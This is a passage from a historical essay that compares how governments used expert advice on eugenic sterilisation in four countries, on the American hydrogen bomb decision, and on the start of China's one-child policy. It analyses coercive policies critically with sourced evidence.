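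Surgeons sterilised an estimated 8,300 Virginians under the law by 1972. Wellerstein puts the national total at more than 64,000, and Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927) puts it at almost 70,000, including about 20,000 in California.

### Germany

German officials drafted a sterilisation law in 1932, before the Nazis took power. *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on one of the psychiatrists involved in German eugenics, traces the draft partly to Laughlin's book. The draft required the patient's consent, but Hitler's government removed that requirement and passed a law on 14 July 1933 that made sterilisation compulsory. It delayed publishing the law until it had signed a treaty with the Vatican later that month. The law covered congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, hereditary deafness and severe alcoholism, among other conditions.

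The leading adviser was Ernst Rüdin, a psychiatrist who studied inheritance in Munich. He chaired the interior ministry's committee on racial hygiene, worked on the law and helped write its official commentary. His research did not support the law very well. If a single recessive gene caused schizophrenia, about 25 per cent of the children in the families he studied should have had it. He found 5 per cent and did not change his views, according to *'Almost nothing is firmly established'*, a history of genetics in mental health science. A later manuscript on manic depression also failed to show the pattern he expected, and he never published it (Kösters and colleagues, 2015, *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922–1925 Study*). In the commentary, he presented his schizophrenia results as much more conclusive than he had before, and extended them to other diagnoses.

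Rüdin therefore failed the test of candour. It's less clear that his advice changed the decision, since Hitler had called for sterilisation in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s and would probably have found another professor to defend it. Rüdin and his colleagues had more influence on the law's contents and on its standing among doctors, who had to report patients and operate on them. Doctors sterilised 350,000 to 400,000 people between 1934 and 1945.

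### Sweden

Sweden shows that a democracy with a growing welfare state could adopt the advice. In 1921 its parliament founded the State Institute for Racial Biology, and *Race biology*, a history of the field, records support from virtually all politicians, including the leaders of the Social Democrats and the Conservatives. An act of 1934, in force from 1935, let doctors sterilise some patients without their consent, mainly people whom officials considered incapable of giving it. A second act, in 1941, extended sterilisation to people with an "asocial" way of life. Nils von Hofsten, an Uppsala zoologist, was the adviser chiefly responsible for the second act, and he also vetted individual applications for the operation.

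Surgeons in Sweden had sterilised about 63,000 people by the time a law requiring consent in every case took effect in 1976. That is nearly 1 per cent of the population, a larger share than in Nazi Germany, although the German figure covers eleven years and the Swedish one about forty. The Swedish total also includes many women who wanted the operation. A government inquiry reported in 2000 that roughly 21,000 people had been sterilised by force and about 6,000 more had agreed under pressure. Officials could press a patient quite easily, for instance by making the operation a condition of leaving an institution.

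### Britain

Britain had already followed some eugenic advice. The Eugenics Society successfully lobbied for the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which let authorities confine feeble-minded people in institutions. In 1929 an official committee estimated that England and Wales had 300,000 "mental defectives", apparently almost twice as many as 20 years earlier, and the Society pressed for sterilisation as well.

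On 21 July 1931, Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce the Society's bill. Sterilisation under the bill would require the consent of the patient, a relative or guardian, the mental health regulator and a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates. But according to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Church told members that he personally considered the bill "merely a first step" towards a compulsory law.

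Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and Labour MP, replied that this was class legislation. He said no expert had proposed sterilising Europe's royal families, although some carried haemophilia. He thought the consent of a person with the mind of a child of ten was worthless, and he asked where the state would stop once it could maim one person for the good of others. But he wanted to keep the people concerned segregated, and he warned that sterilised patients would spread disease if they lived freely. After hearing only these two speeches, the House voted 167 to 89 against allowing the bill to be introduced. Labour members cast 130 of the votes against, but some, including Ellen Wilkinson, voted in favour.

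The Society then changed its argument. Its secretary, Carlos Blacker, argued that rich people could already pay a surgeon privately and that the law should give the poor the same choice. Aylward and McGuire found that he drafted a letter to the press for "Mr H", a working man with deformed hands and feet whose sterilisation members of the Society had paid for. The Society reprinted the letter as a leaflet. In the Commons in 1937, the Liberal MP Sir Francis Acland cited a letter as the testimony of a man with an inherited deformity, and its story and wording match Blacker's draft.

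Meanwhile the government had sought advice of its own. In 1932 it set up a departmental committee under Sir Laurence Brock, the head of the mental health regulator. Fisher and Tredgold both joined it, and like Brock they belonged to the Eugenics Society. The historian John Macnicol has argued that Brock used his position to help the Society's campaign. After 36 meetings and 60 witnesses, the committee reported unanimously in January 1934. It rejected compulsion and recommended that doctors be free to sterilise, at their own request, people in any of these groups:

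- people with a mental defect or a history of mental disorder
- people with a grave physical disability that they could pass on
- people whose family history suggested that they might transmit mental defect or disorder

Two doctors would have to recommend each operation, and the Minister of Health would have to approve it.

The committee had asked local authorities to trace the children of 3,733 defective parents. Hugh Molson, a Conservative, reported the results to the Commons (Hansard, 1934). Of 8,841 children, 2,001 had died, and more than 40 per cent of the survivors aged seven or over were "sub-normal". Molson gave no comparable figures for other children from equally poor homes, so the survey could not separate the effects of inheritance from those of poverty and neglect. He seems to have seen this difficulty, because he added that defective people should not have children even if their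 condition was not largely hereditary.

Private business interrupted Molson's debate at 7.30 p.m., and the debate resumed at 10.59, a minute before the House's usual deadline. Local authorities sent a deputation to the minister in 1935, and by 1937 supporters could also cite the Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons and a national conference of Labour women. That year another Conservative, Archibald James, asked the government to reconsider the report. Hansard's *Voluntary sterilisation* records the debate, including the most careful argument by any British opponent. D. N. Pritt, a Labour lawyer, accepted that many patients could understand the operation, but said it was an "abuse of language" to call the decision voluntary if a mental home offered an inmate discharge in return for sterilisation. Swedish officials could put the same kind of pressure on patients.

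Kingsley Wood, the Minister of Health, declined to act. He said there was no proof that mental deficiency was becoming more common, and that no foreign law had yet produced significant results. He added that doctors disagreed and that many people objected on religious grounds. James withdrew his motion, and no later government took up the committee's plan.

### Better experts

One explanation of this record is that the experts failed morally and Britain did better because it declined their advice. Another is that governments chose experts who suited them and ignored sounder ones.

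Some experts had sounder views. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* names two left-wing biologists, Lancelot Hogben and J. B. S. Haldane, whose attacks damaged the British eugenics movement. Hogben argued that a gene's effects depend on the environment, so nobody could say how much disability was due to heredity while poor families lived in such bad conditions. Haldane stressed that most affected children had unaffected parents, whom a sterilisation law would miss.

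In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association, led by the psychiatrist Abraham Myerson, published a critical review of eugenic sterilisation. It found no good evidence that mental illness and deficiency were increasing, and no scientific basis for sterilising people because of crime or bad character. The committee opposed compulsory laws but would have allowed voluntary sterilisation for selected conditions, such as Huntington's disease, and in some cases of feeble-mindedness and schizophrenia.

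The charge that governments ignored better experts is much stronger for some decisions than for others. The neurologists' review came too late to influence *Buck v. Bell* or the German law. Punnett's calculation was ten years old when the Supreme Court ruled, but Buck's lawyer called no expert who could have explained it. The charge is strongest against Sweden, which widened its law five years after the review, and against the American states that continued to sterilise people for decades, in North Carolina's case until 1977.

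Even so, better scientists would have corrected only part of the mistake, because most of them accepted the eugenists' aim. Punnett doubted that sterilisation would work quickly, but he was a eugenist too. Tredgold ridiculed Fisher's number in 1930, then joined him in the unanimous report of 1934. A government that listened to the most careful geneticists of the 1930s would probably have adopted a small, voluntary programme. That would have spared hundreds of thousands of people, most of them German, but it would not have addressed whether a state should try to prevent the births of disabled people at all.

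A ruler usually guards against bad advice by asking several experts. This works when they make different mistakes, because they can catch each other's errors. It works much less well when they share a moral assumption. The members of the Brock Committee disagreed about how often "defective" people had "defective" parents, which they could investigate, but they do not seem to have disagreed about whether to aim for fewer such people. Their unanimity was weaker evidence for the policy than it looked, because it came partly from how the government had picked them. A shared moral assumption could have caused the same problem among China's population advisers in the 1970s.

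Many who rejected the aim outright were not scientists, and later readers would often not share their reasons. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in an encyclical of December 1930, arguing that governments have no direct power over the bodies of innocent subjects. The encyclical also condemned contraception. David Logan, a Catholic Labour MP from Liverpool, helped Morgan count the votes against the 1931 bill and spoke against James's motion in 1937. He raised a very good question when he asked who was entitled to set the standard of mental fitness, but he also told the House that people were created only to reproduce. A minister who wanted the best moral adviser in Britain would have had little reason to choose Logan over the Royal College of Physicians.

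### How much was luck

Britain did better than the other three countries by later moral opinion. It probably lost little by the eugenists' own standard, since even James told the Commons that legal sterilisation would have little immediate effect. How much credit Britain deserves depends on why it refused to legalise sterilisation.

Party politics explains much of the vote in 1931, when Labour members supplied most of the opposition and many of them objected to the bill as an attack on the working class. It does not explain why the government did nothing over the next six years. The coalition elected in October 1931 had an enormous Conservative majority and a unanimous report in favour of legislation. Wood never told the Commons that sterilisation was wrong, and he said that opinion was moving in its favour. He seems to have judged that a small reform was not worth a quarrel with the churches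 and part of the medical profession. This evidence suggests that ministers set the advice aside mainly because it was divisive, without deciding whether it was sound.

Hart and Carr, in *Sterilization and the British Conservative party*, give more weight to the campaigners' mistakes. They argue that the Eugenics Society was so unwilling to alienate Labour that it failed to connect sterilisation with Conservative MPs' worries, including the economic depression. If they are right, a more skilful lobby might have won. Timing probably also helped the opponents. The Brock Committee reported in the month the German law came into force. In 1937 the Labour member J. J. Jones used Germany as a warning, although Pritt thought the Nazis ran their programme too indecently for a fair comparison. American campaigners had an easier task because they could fail in one state and still win in another, whereas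 the British needed a majority in a single Parliament.

Luck is only part of the explanation. The religious and class objections that made the subject awkward for ministers were moral objections, whatever one thinks of the reasoning behind them, and the people who held them had votes. Catholics in Germany objected too, but Hitler's government could override them. Swedish eugenists faced no comparable bloc, since the country was overwhelmingly Lutheran and its main parties agreed. Four countries are too few to show which difference mattered most, but the comparison suggests that Britain was protected less by choosing better experts than by letting people outside the experts' circle obstruct them.

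The protection was also incomplete. The Brock plan was voluntary, so the policy Britain avoided was milder than the German law, though Sweden's experience suggests that officials would have put pressure on some patients. The 1913 Act already kept many people from having children by confining them. Church told the Commons in 1931 that institutions held about 25,000 mental defectives, and Morgan, his chief opponent, wanted segregation to continue. Parliament did not repeal the Act until 1959.

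## American scientists' advice on atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945–1950

The eugenists gave four governments a moral judgment with a scientist's authority, and three acted on it. Between 1945 and 1950, some of the most eminent physicists in the United States openly told their government that they objected to its weapons plans on moral grounds. Having helped build the atomic bomb, they knew the subject as well as anyone. President Harry Truman still approved the use of the atomic bomb against Japan and then ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

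### A demonstration on a barren island

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. In a report dated 11 June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on anyone (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*).

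Their main concern was the arms race that would follow the war. They thought only an agreement to control nuclear weapons could prevent it, and that few nations would trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and then dropped it without warning. If agreement was impossible, they argued, the United States should delay the race by not revealing that the bomb worked while it built up a stockpile. In that case a demonstration would have been a mistake too, so their proposal for one depended on the hope of control. They expected rivals to need three or four years to make up the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

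The Franck Report largely advised the government on how to achieve a goal it already had, a secure peace. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would undermine that goal. The report also called the bomb an indiscriminate way of destroying civilian life, but Franck's group would have accepted its use after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public agreed.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up an Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on atomic policy. Its Scientific Panel consisted of the physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They did not explain why a demonstration would fail.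 They also disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems, which seems inconsistent with recommending the bombing of Japan. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June and advised using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

In July Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, circulated a petition in which he and about 70 colleagues asked Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender, and give it a chance to accept them, before using atomic bombs. Officials never passed the petition on to Truman. The Nuclear Museum reports that Franck had taken his report to Washington on 12 June to present to Stimson, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. There is no good evidence that Truman read the report.

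Truman may not have made much of a decision in 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that he took no part in deciding to use the bomb, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), a summary of his case by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. Truman did agree to spare Kyoto. *The Burden of the Bomb*, The Cipher Brief's review of Wellerstein's book, adds that Truman seems to have believed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were mainly military targets. If so, he could hardly have weighed the objection to destroying a city, because he did not know the bomb would destroy one. The dissenting scientists of 1945 were candid, but Truman had not asked for their advice and probably never received it. Scientists' objections did reach him in 1949.

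### The Super

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. On 5 October Lewis Strauss proposed an intensive effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran the American weapons programme. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger. The only limit on the explosion's size was the difficulty of delivering the bomb.

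Scientists expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. The area a bomb destroys grows in proportion to the two-thirds power of its energy, so the Super would destroy an area about 20 to 100 times as large, up to roughly 1,000 square miles.

Nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist who had promoted the idea since 1942, recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of eleven months. Teller now campaigned for a crash programme, as did Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez. They had a powerful ally in Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Lawrence and Alvarez told him they feared for the first time that America might lose a war.

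### The weekend of 28–30 October

The AEC put the question to its outside scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. Eight of its nine members came to Washington:

- Oppenheimer, the chairman
- James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard
- Lee DuBridge, a physicist and the president of Caltech
- Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both physicists with Nobel prizes
- Cyril Smith, a metallurgist
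- Hartley Rowe, an engineer
- Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had signed the Franck Report in 1945, but he now wrote that he could not conclude that the country should refrain from a great effort on the Super, though he deplored the prospect.

The members questioned diplomats, physicists and generals. Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that the Super's main value would be psychological. They were still divided on the Saturday. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, who was there. Conant opposed the bomb "on moral grounds". Buckley saw no moral difference between a smaller weapon and a larger one, and Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Fermi thought the country had to explore the weapon and could decide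 later whether to use it. Rabi also favoured going ahead.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that no member would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and that all of them thought it wrong to commit the country to an "all-out effort" at that moment. They had serious technical doubts, but they gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, so they could not argue that it was impossible. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more fissionable material and for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield.

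The members disagreed about what the United States should promise, and explained their positions in two annexes. Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley wanted to renounce the Super unconditionally. They concluded that its dangers to mankind far outweighed any military advantage. They wrote that the only reason to have such a bomb was to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter civilians. Because its destructive power had no upper limit, it "might become a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. By renouncing the Super, the United States could also set an example that put some limit on "the totality of war".

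Fermi and Rabi used more absolute language. They said nobody who granted an enemy civilian any individuality and dignity could justify using the Super, and they called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their recommendation was conditional. They wanted Truman to declare it wrong to begin developing such a weapon, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build one. They did not say what he should do if the others refused. The Department of Energy's *Research*, part of the AEC's official history, presumes that they would then have reluctantly favoured development.

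The conclusions fit the arguments rather badly. The six men who had weighed costs against benefits opposed building the Super under any conditions, while Fermi and Rabi, who called it evil in any light, left room for building it. Fermi and Rabi could be consistent if they thought it wrong to start the race but permissible to own a Super as a deterrent once a rival had one. Yet they also believed that atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Super, which removes the obvious reason for matching it. The scientists had only one weekend, and, as Galison and Bernstein point out, the two groups never argued the issue out with each other.

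### The argument reaches Truman

The AEC split three to two. In November, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, which contained the commissioners' opinions, with the committee's report attached. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super "at this time". Smyth added that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and he wanted to review the refusal early. Strauss and Gordon Dean preferred to approach the Soviet government secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop a Super about as fast as the United States, and that American instruments would probably detect the first Soviet test.

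McMahon attacked the scientists' ethics in a 5,000-word letter to Truman. He saw "no moral dividing line" between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He wrote that one Super might scorch 1,000 square miles, but so might 143 atomic bombs. The objection was strong because the advisers had just asked for more atomic bombs.

DuBridge gave a partial answer in December. He argued that whatever the country's moral position was, a great step towards "weapons of terror" would make it worse, so one could oppose the Super without believing that atomic bombs were moral. He also tried to show that the military gain was small. He estimated that about thirty atomic bombs could probably do a Super's work against any real target, and calculated that one Super would use the materials and reactor time for eight atomic bombs. With other costs included, he thought the Super would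 be only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed. A general could aim an atomic bomb at an airfield or an army, but the Super was too large for much except a city. McMahon's comparison leaves out that difference, because it is based on someone using 143 atomic bombs to flatten the same area as one Super.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff read the scientists' case and sent a rebuttal on 13 January 1950. They said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the Super if the United States did not. They denied wanting to destroy cities for their own sake, and wrote that in war it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another". They considered war itself immoral and blamed whoever started it. Within a week Truman said that the paper made a lot of sense. Lilienthal wanted to show it to the General Advisory Committee, but the White House told him that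 Truman regarded it as confidential advice, so the scientists had no chance to respond.

### Seven minutes on 31 January

In November Truman had appointed a special committee of the National Security Council to advise him. Its members were Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. They met only twice, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. Lilienthal opposed the Super and Johnson wanted it, so the committee's recommendation depended on Acheson. He consulted Oppenheimer, but afterwards told an associate that he could not understand how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

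At their second meeting, on the morning of 31 January, the three agreed to recommend continuing the work, at least as far as a test. Acheson's draft deferred any decision on producing the bombs, but he removed that provision at Johnson's request. Lilienthal went along reluctantly and read a statement of his objections. He wanted the government to examine its reliance on weapons of mass destruction before adding a larger one, and he no longer thought the moral issue was central. Acheson disagreed with little of this but said pressure from Congress was too great to allow a delay.

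They used Johnson's existing 12.30 appointment with the president. According to the Department of Energy history, they went in at about 12.35 and were out before 12.45. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman told the three that he thought the United States should never use these weapons, but that Soviet behaviour left no choice except to make them. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman interrupted to say that a quiet review would have been possible if a senator had not mentioned the Super on television.

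Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, gave a more famous account of the meeting. In it, Truman asks, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nods, and Truman says that in that case they have no choice. Arneson was not in the room and probably heard the story from Acheson, so his wording is uncertain. Both accounts still give the same reason for the decision.

The meeting was short because Truman had largely made up his mind. He had received the scientists' report nearly twelve weeks earlier and had endorsed the Joint Chiefs' reasoning by 19 January. On the afternoon of the meeting, he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. On 10 March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the bomb.

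### Changes of mind

The scientists' moral opposition to the Super may not have been settled when the president overruled it. Galison and Bernstein traced the scientists' positions back to the war and found that most had reversed themselves at least once. The table shows whether five of them favoured developing the Super.

| Scientist | 1944 to June 1945 | September 1945 | 1947 to early October 1949 | 30 October 1949 |
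|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if others pledged restraint |
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | For, uneasily | Against |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Little interest, then for | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For, by 1948 | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

Compton changed his mind most strikingly. In September 1945 he wrote on behalf of the Scientific Panel that its members would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with a hydrogen bomb. Within three years he believed that America should be the first to have one.

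Some of these changes were reasonable, since someone could oppose the Super in 1945 and accept it two years later without changing their moral principles. The moral case for restraint depends partly on whether a rival will also hold back, and that became much less likely between 1945 and 1947, when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control.

The reversals of October 1949 are harder to explain in this way, because a Soviet atomic bomb hardly made Soviet restraint more likely. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the unconditional renunciation. One explanation is that the proposal had changed from the slow research the committee had supported for nearly three years to a crash programme. But the majority could have recommended continuing the slow research, and they instead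 recommended stopping altogether. In December Buckley did propose more study without a crash programme.

Conant's influence probably mattered more. Lilienthal thought that without Conant the committee might well have favoured the Super, and Oppenheimer later suggested that going along with him had been a mistake. Conant opposed the weapon partly because he found it repellent and partly because he feared that relying on it would distract the country from building up its conventional forces in Europe.

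Events after the decision showed how much the objections depended on circumstances. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist, told the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in February 1950 that developing the Super was "morally wrong", but that a war might change his mind. After fighting broke out in Korea that June, he agreed to consult on the project, hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. Fermi also went to Los Alamos to help. Their later work on the bomb does not make the advice of 30 October wrong, but it does show that Truman was not hearing a long-held consensus. A president who knew the history could fairly have asked what had changed.

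### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that weekend that if the United States did not build the Super, the Soviet Union would not either. This prediction was the weakest part of the majority's case. Bundy, who became Oppenheimer's friend and thought he was right more often than his enemies were, found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for believing it.

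The Soviet evidence mostly counts against the scientists who hoped the Soviet Union would match American restraint on the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists knew from their own research and from Fuchs that such a bomb might be possible, and Bundy found no sign that Stalin's government hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948 and later became the country's best-known dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb programme. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness to exploit. This is an informed guess, because Sakharov was a young physicist who had no part in Stalin's decisions. But he had no reason later in life to flatter American hawks, and his account fits the speed of the Soviet programme, which tested its first thermonuclear device in August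 1953, nine months after the first American test.

Fermi and Rabi had a better plan, a mutual pledge not to build the Super, which did not require anyone to trust Stalin. Nobody could be sure that a Super worked without exploding one, and American aircraft had just detected debris from a much smaller Soviet test. The pledge would therefore have worked as a test ban that each side could enforce from outside the other's territory, without the inspectors the Soviet Union had always refused. Stalin might still have rejected the pledge, or signed it and prepared a test in secret.

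The physicist Herbert York, whose work Bundy reports, assessed how much such a betrayal would have harmed the United States. He compared the tests each side carried out and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still developed its own bombs in time. It would also have had a far larger stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. The Soviet tests support his conclusion, since the 1953 device was much weaker than the American one and Soviet scientists did not explode a bomb in the megaton range until November 1955. But York had the benefit of hindsight. In 1949 American intelligence could not rule out that the Soviet Union was ahead, and Bundy thought a president who had held back alone would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to break through.

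Bundy concluded that Truman chose correctly between the options put to him, but he slightly overstated the case in saying that nobody presented the possibility of a test ban. Truman learned from the AEC's memorandum of the conditional pledge, Dean and Strauss's idea of a secret approach, and the likelihood of detecting a Soviet test. Nobody combined these into a plan, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. Oppenheimer understood the idea of a test ban, but he warned George Kennan of the State Department that the government would not approve any looser arms-control scheme in time to affect the decision. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, tried to revive the idea before the first American hydrogen bomb test. He took it to Acheson, who thought it was too late.

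On this evidence, unilateral restraint would very probably have failed. A mutual ban had a better chance, though perhaps still a poor one, and the United States would have lost little by trying for one.

### What Truman rejected

The scientists' advice of 1949 passed the first two of the five tests. The AEC asked for it, and the committee told Truman something he did not want to hear. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. The advice failed the third test because Truman did not follow it, which left no decision to judge by the fourth. The fifth test has no clear answer. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, but the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of them, and nobody can say whether a world with only atomic bombs would have been safer.

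Truman's reasons for rejecting the majority annex are clearer than his reasons for rejecting the minority one. The majority thought that the United States should not build the Super even if the Soviet Union did. Truman refused that outright, so he rejected their moral conclusion as well as their forecast that atomic bombs would be deterrent enough. He seems to have given the moral argument some weight, since he said that the United States should never use the weapon, but he did not accept that the country should therefore go without it.

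Truman had much less reason to disagree with Fermi and Rabi, who had left room for building the Super if others would not renounce it. His disagreement with them was about a forecast, since he and Acheson doubted that the Soviet government would keep an agreement. If Arneson's story is accurate, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb, which none of the scientists had denied, and did not ask for that forecast. The case for a pledge depended on whether the Russians would build it if the United States offered to stop, and no one raises that question in either account of the meeting.

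## China's one-child policy, 1979–2015

A group of Chinese engineers, led by the missile-control expert Song Jian, projected China's population a century ahead and concluded that most couples should have only one child. They presented this moral advice to their leaders as a calculation, whereas the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb thirty years earlier had told Truman openly that their objection was moral. The Communist Party called for the one-child limit in September 1980, and the government kept versions of it until the end of 2015.

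### Before the policy

Chinese birth rates were already falling fast when the one-child policy began. The total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age lasted throughout her life, fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978 (Gu and Cai, 2011). In those years, the government ran a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which set high minimum ages for marriage, required at least four years between births, and limited couples to two children in cities and three in the countryside. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that the campaign relied heavily on coercion. Local officials tracked women's menstrual cycles, harassed women with unauthorised pregnancies until they had abortions, and threatened to deny the baby the registration it needed for rations and school.

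The leaders who took over after Mao Zedong's death in 1976 wanted incomes to rise quickly, and they had reason to worry about population growth. In 1963 alone, 29 million children were born, and that generation was about to look for work. Food production barely kept ahead of population growth. In *Population and Employment in China*, the Harvard demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1982) estimated that net grain imports used up about a third of export income in 1979.

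### Projecting a century ahead

Song first encountered the subject in 1978 on a visit to Europe, where his hosts gave him papers on forecasting population with control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. He gave the papers to a colleague, Li Guangyuan, who collected figures from the statistics bureau and the police ministry and began running them through a computer. This account comes from *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* (Liang, 2009), a history of the policy's origins by Liang Zhongtang, a demographer who became one of the policy's most persistent opponents. An admiring profile, China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011), dates his work to 1977 or earlier. It credits him with finding that the population had grown by an average of 2.5 per cent a year for ten years and would reach four billion by 2050. The ten-year average was a poor guide because growth had slowed to 1.57 per cent by 1975.

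This kind of projection starts with the number of people at each age. For each future year, the computer moves every group up by one year, subtracts deaths, and adds births, calculated from the number of women of childbearing age and an assumed fertility rate. Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned that China was heading for 4.26 billion people by 2080. The projected total gets that high only if women are assumed to go on having about three children each for a century.

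A much cruder projection shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a country has one billion people, a generation lasts 25 years, and 2.1 births per woman keep the population constant. Each generation is then the size of the last multiplied by the fertility rate divided by 2.1. With three births per woman, that factor is 1.43, and the population reaches about 4.2 billion after four generations, or 100 years.

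| Births per woman | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.43 billion | 2.04 billion | 4.16 billion |
| 2.7 | 1.29 billion | 1.65 billion | 2.73 billion |
| 2.1 | 1.00 billion | 1.00 billion | 1.00 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.71 billion | 0.51 billion | 0.26 billion |

The top row comes close to Song's figure partly by luck, since this version ignores the population's age structure, but the comparison between rows holds. Replacing a round fertility rate of 3 with 2.7, the rate China had reached by 1978, lowers the projection by 1.4 billion people. There was also no reason to expect a rate that had halved in eight years to stop falling.

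Age structure gave the leaders a better argument. A population with many young people keeps growing for decades after couples start having only enough children to replace themselves. Keyfitz calculated that even if Chinese births had dropped to that level in 1980, the population would have passed 1.5 billion by 2075. To prevent this, couples would have had to average fewer than two children for a while. Whether to prevent it depends on whether 1.5 billion people is too many, and a population projection can't show that.

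### An optimum of 700 million

Song also estimated how many people China could support in comfort. He adapted ideas from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used computer models to predict that the world would run short of resources. He based his estimates first on China's food, then on its fresh water and capital, and each time arrived at 700 million or fewer. China already had about a billion people.

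Song's estimate of how many people China could feed depended partly on a value judgment. He assumed that food production would grow by 150 per cent over a century and that each person should eat 85 grams of protein a day, 70 to 80 per cent of it from animals, which gave a maximum of 680 million people. The growth in production is a forecast, but the diet is a judgment about how well future people should live and how much smaller the population should be to allow it. The same food would support 963 million people if each ate 60 grams of protein with the same share from animals, and more if they ate less meat.

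Control theory suited this way of thinking. An engineer who guides a missile takes the target as given and calculates the inputs that will reach it. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who studied the policy's origins for years, told Marketplace (2010) that Song used identical formulas for missiles and for people. His target was about 700 million people in 2080, and his input was the number of births per woman. Given that target, the mathematics implied that women should have closer to one child than two.

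Keyfitz gave a simple formula for checking this. If annual births and death rates stay constant, the population eventually equals annual births multiplied by life expectancy. With a life expectancy of 70 years, 10 million births a year lead to a population of 700 million, and 15 million lead to 1,050 million. China was having about 17 million. Keyfitz found that an immediate cut to 10 million would hold women to less than one child on average during the 1990s, and that by the mid-2040s there would be 53 people over 65 for every 100 of working age. With 15 million births a year, that ratio would peak at 37 per 100. He also pointed out that a planner could set a different condition, such as a limit on the number of old people per worker. Equally sound calculations would then have led planners to recommend more births.

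Song published the protein standard, but a minister who heard that scientists had calculated China's "optimal" population had little reason to ask what diet the calculation assumed. Song's equations also had no term for what officials would have to do to a woman who became pregnant a second time, whereas at least some eugenists had openly discussed the right they wanted to take away.

### From Chengdu to the Open Letter

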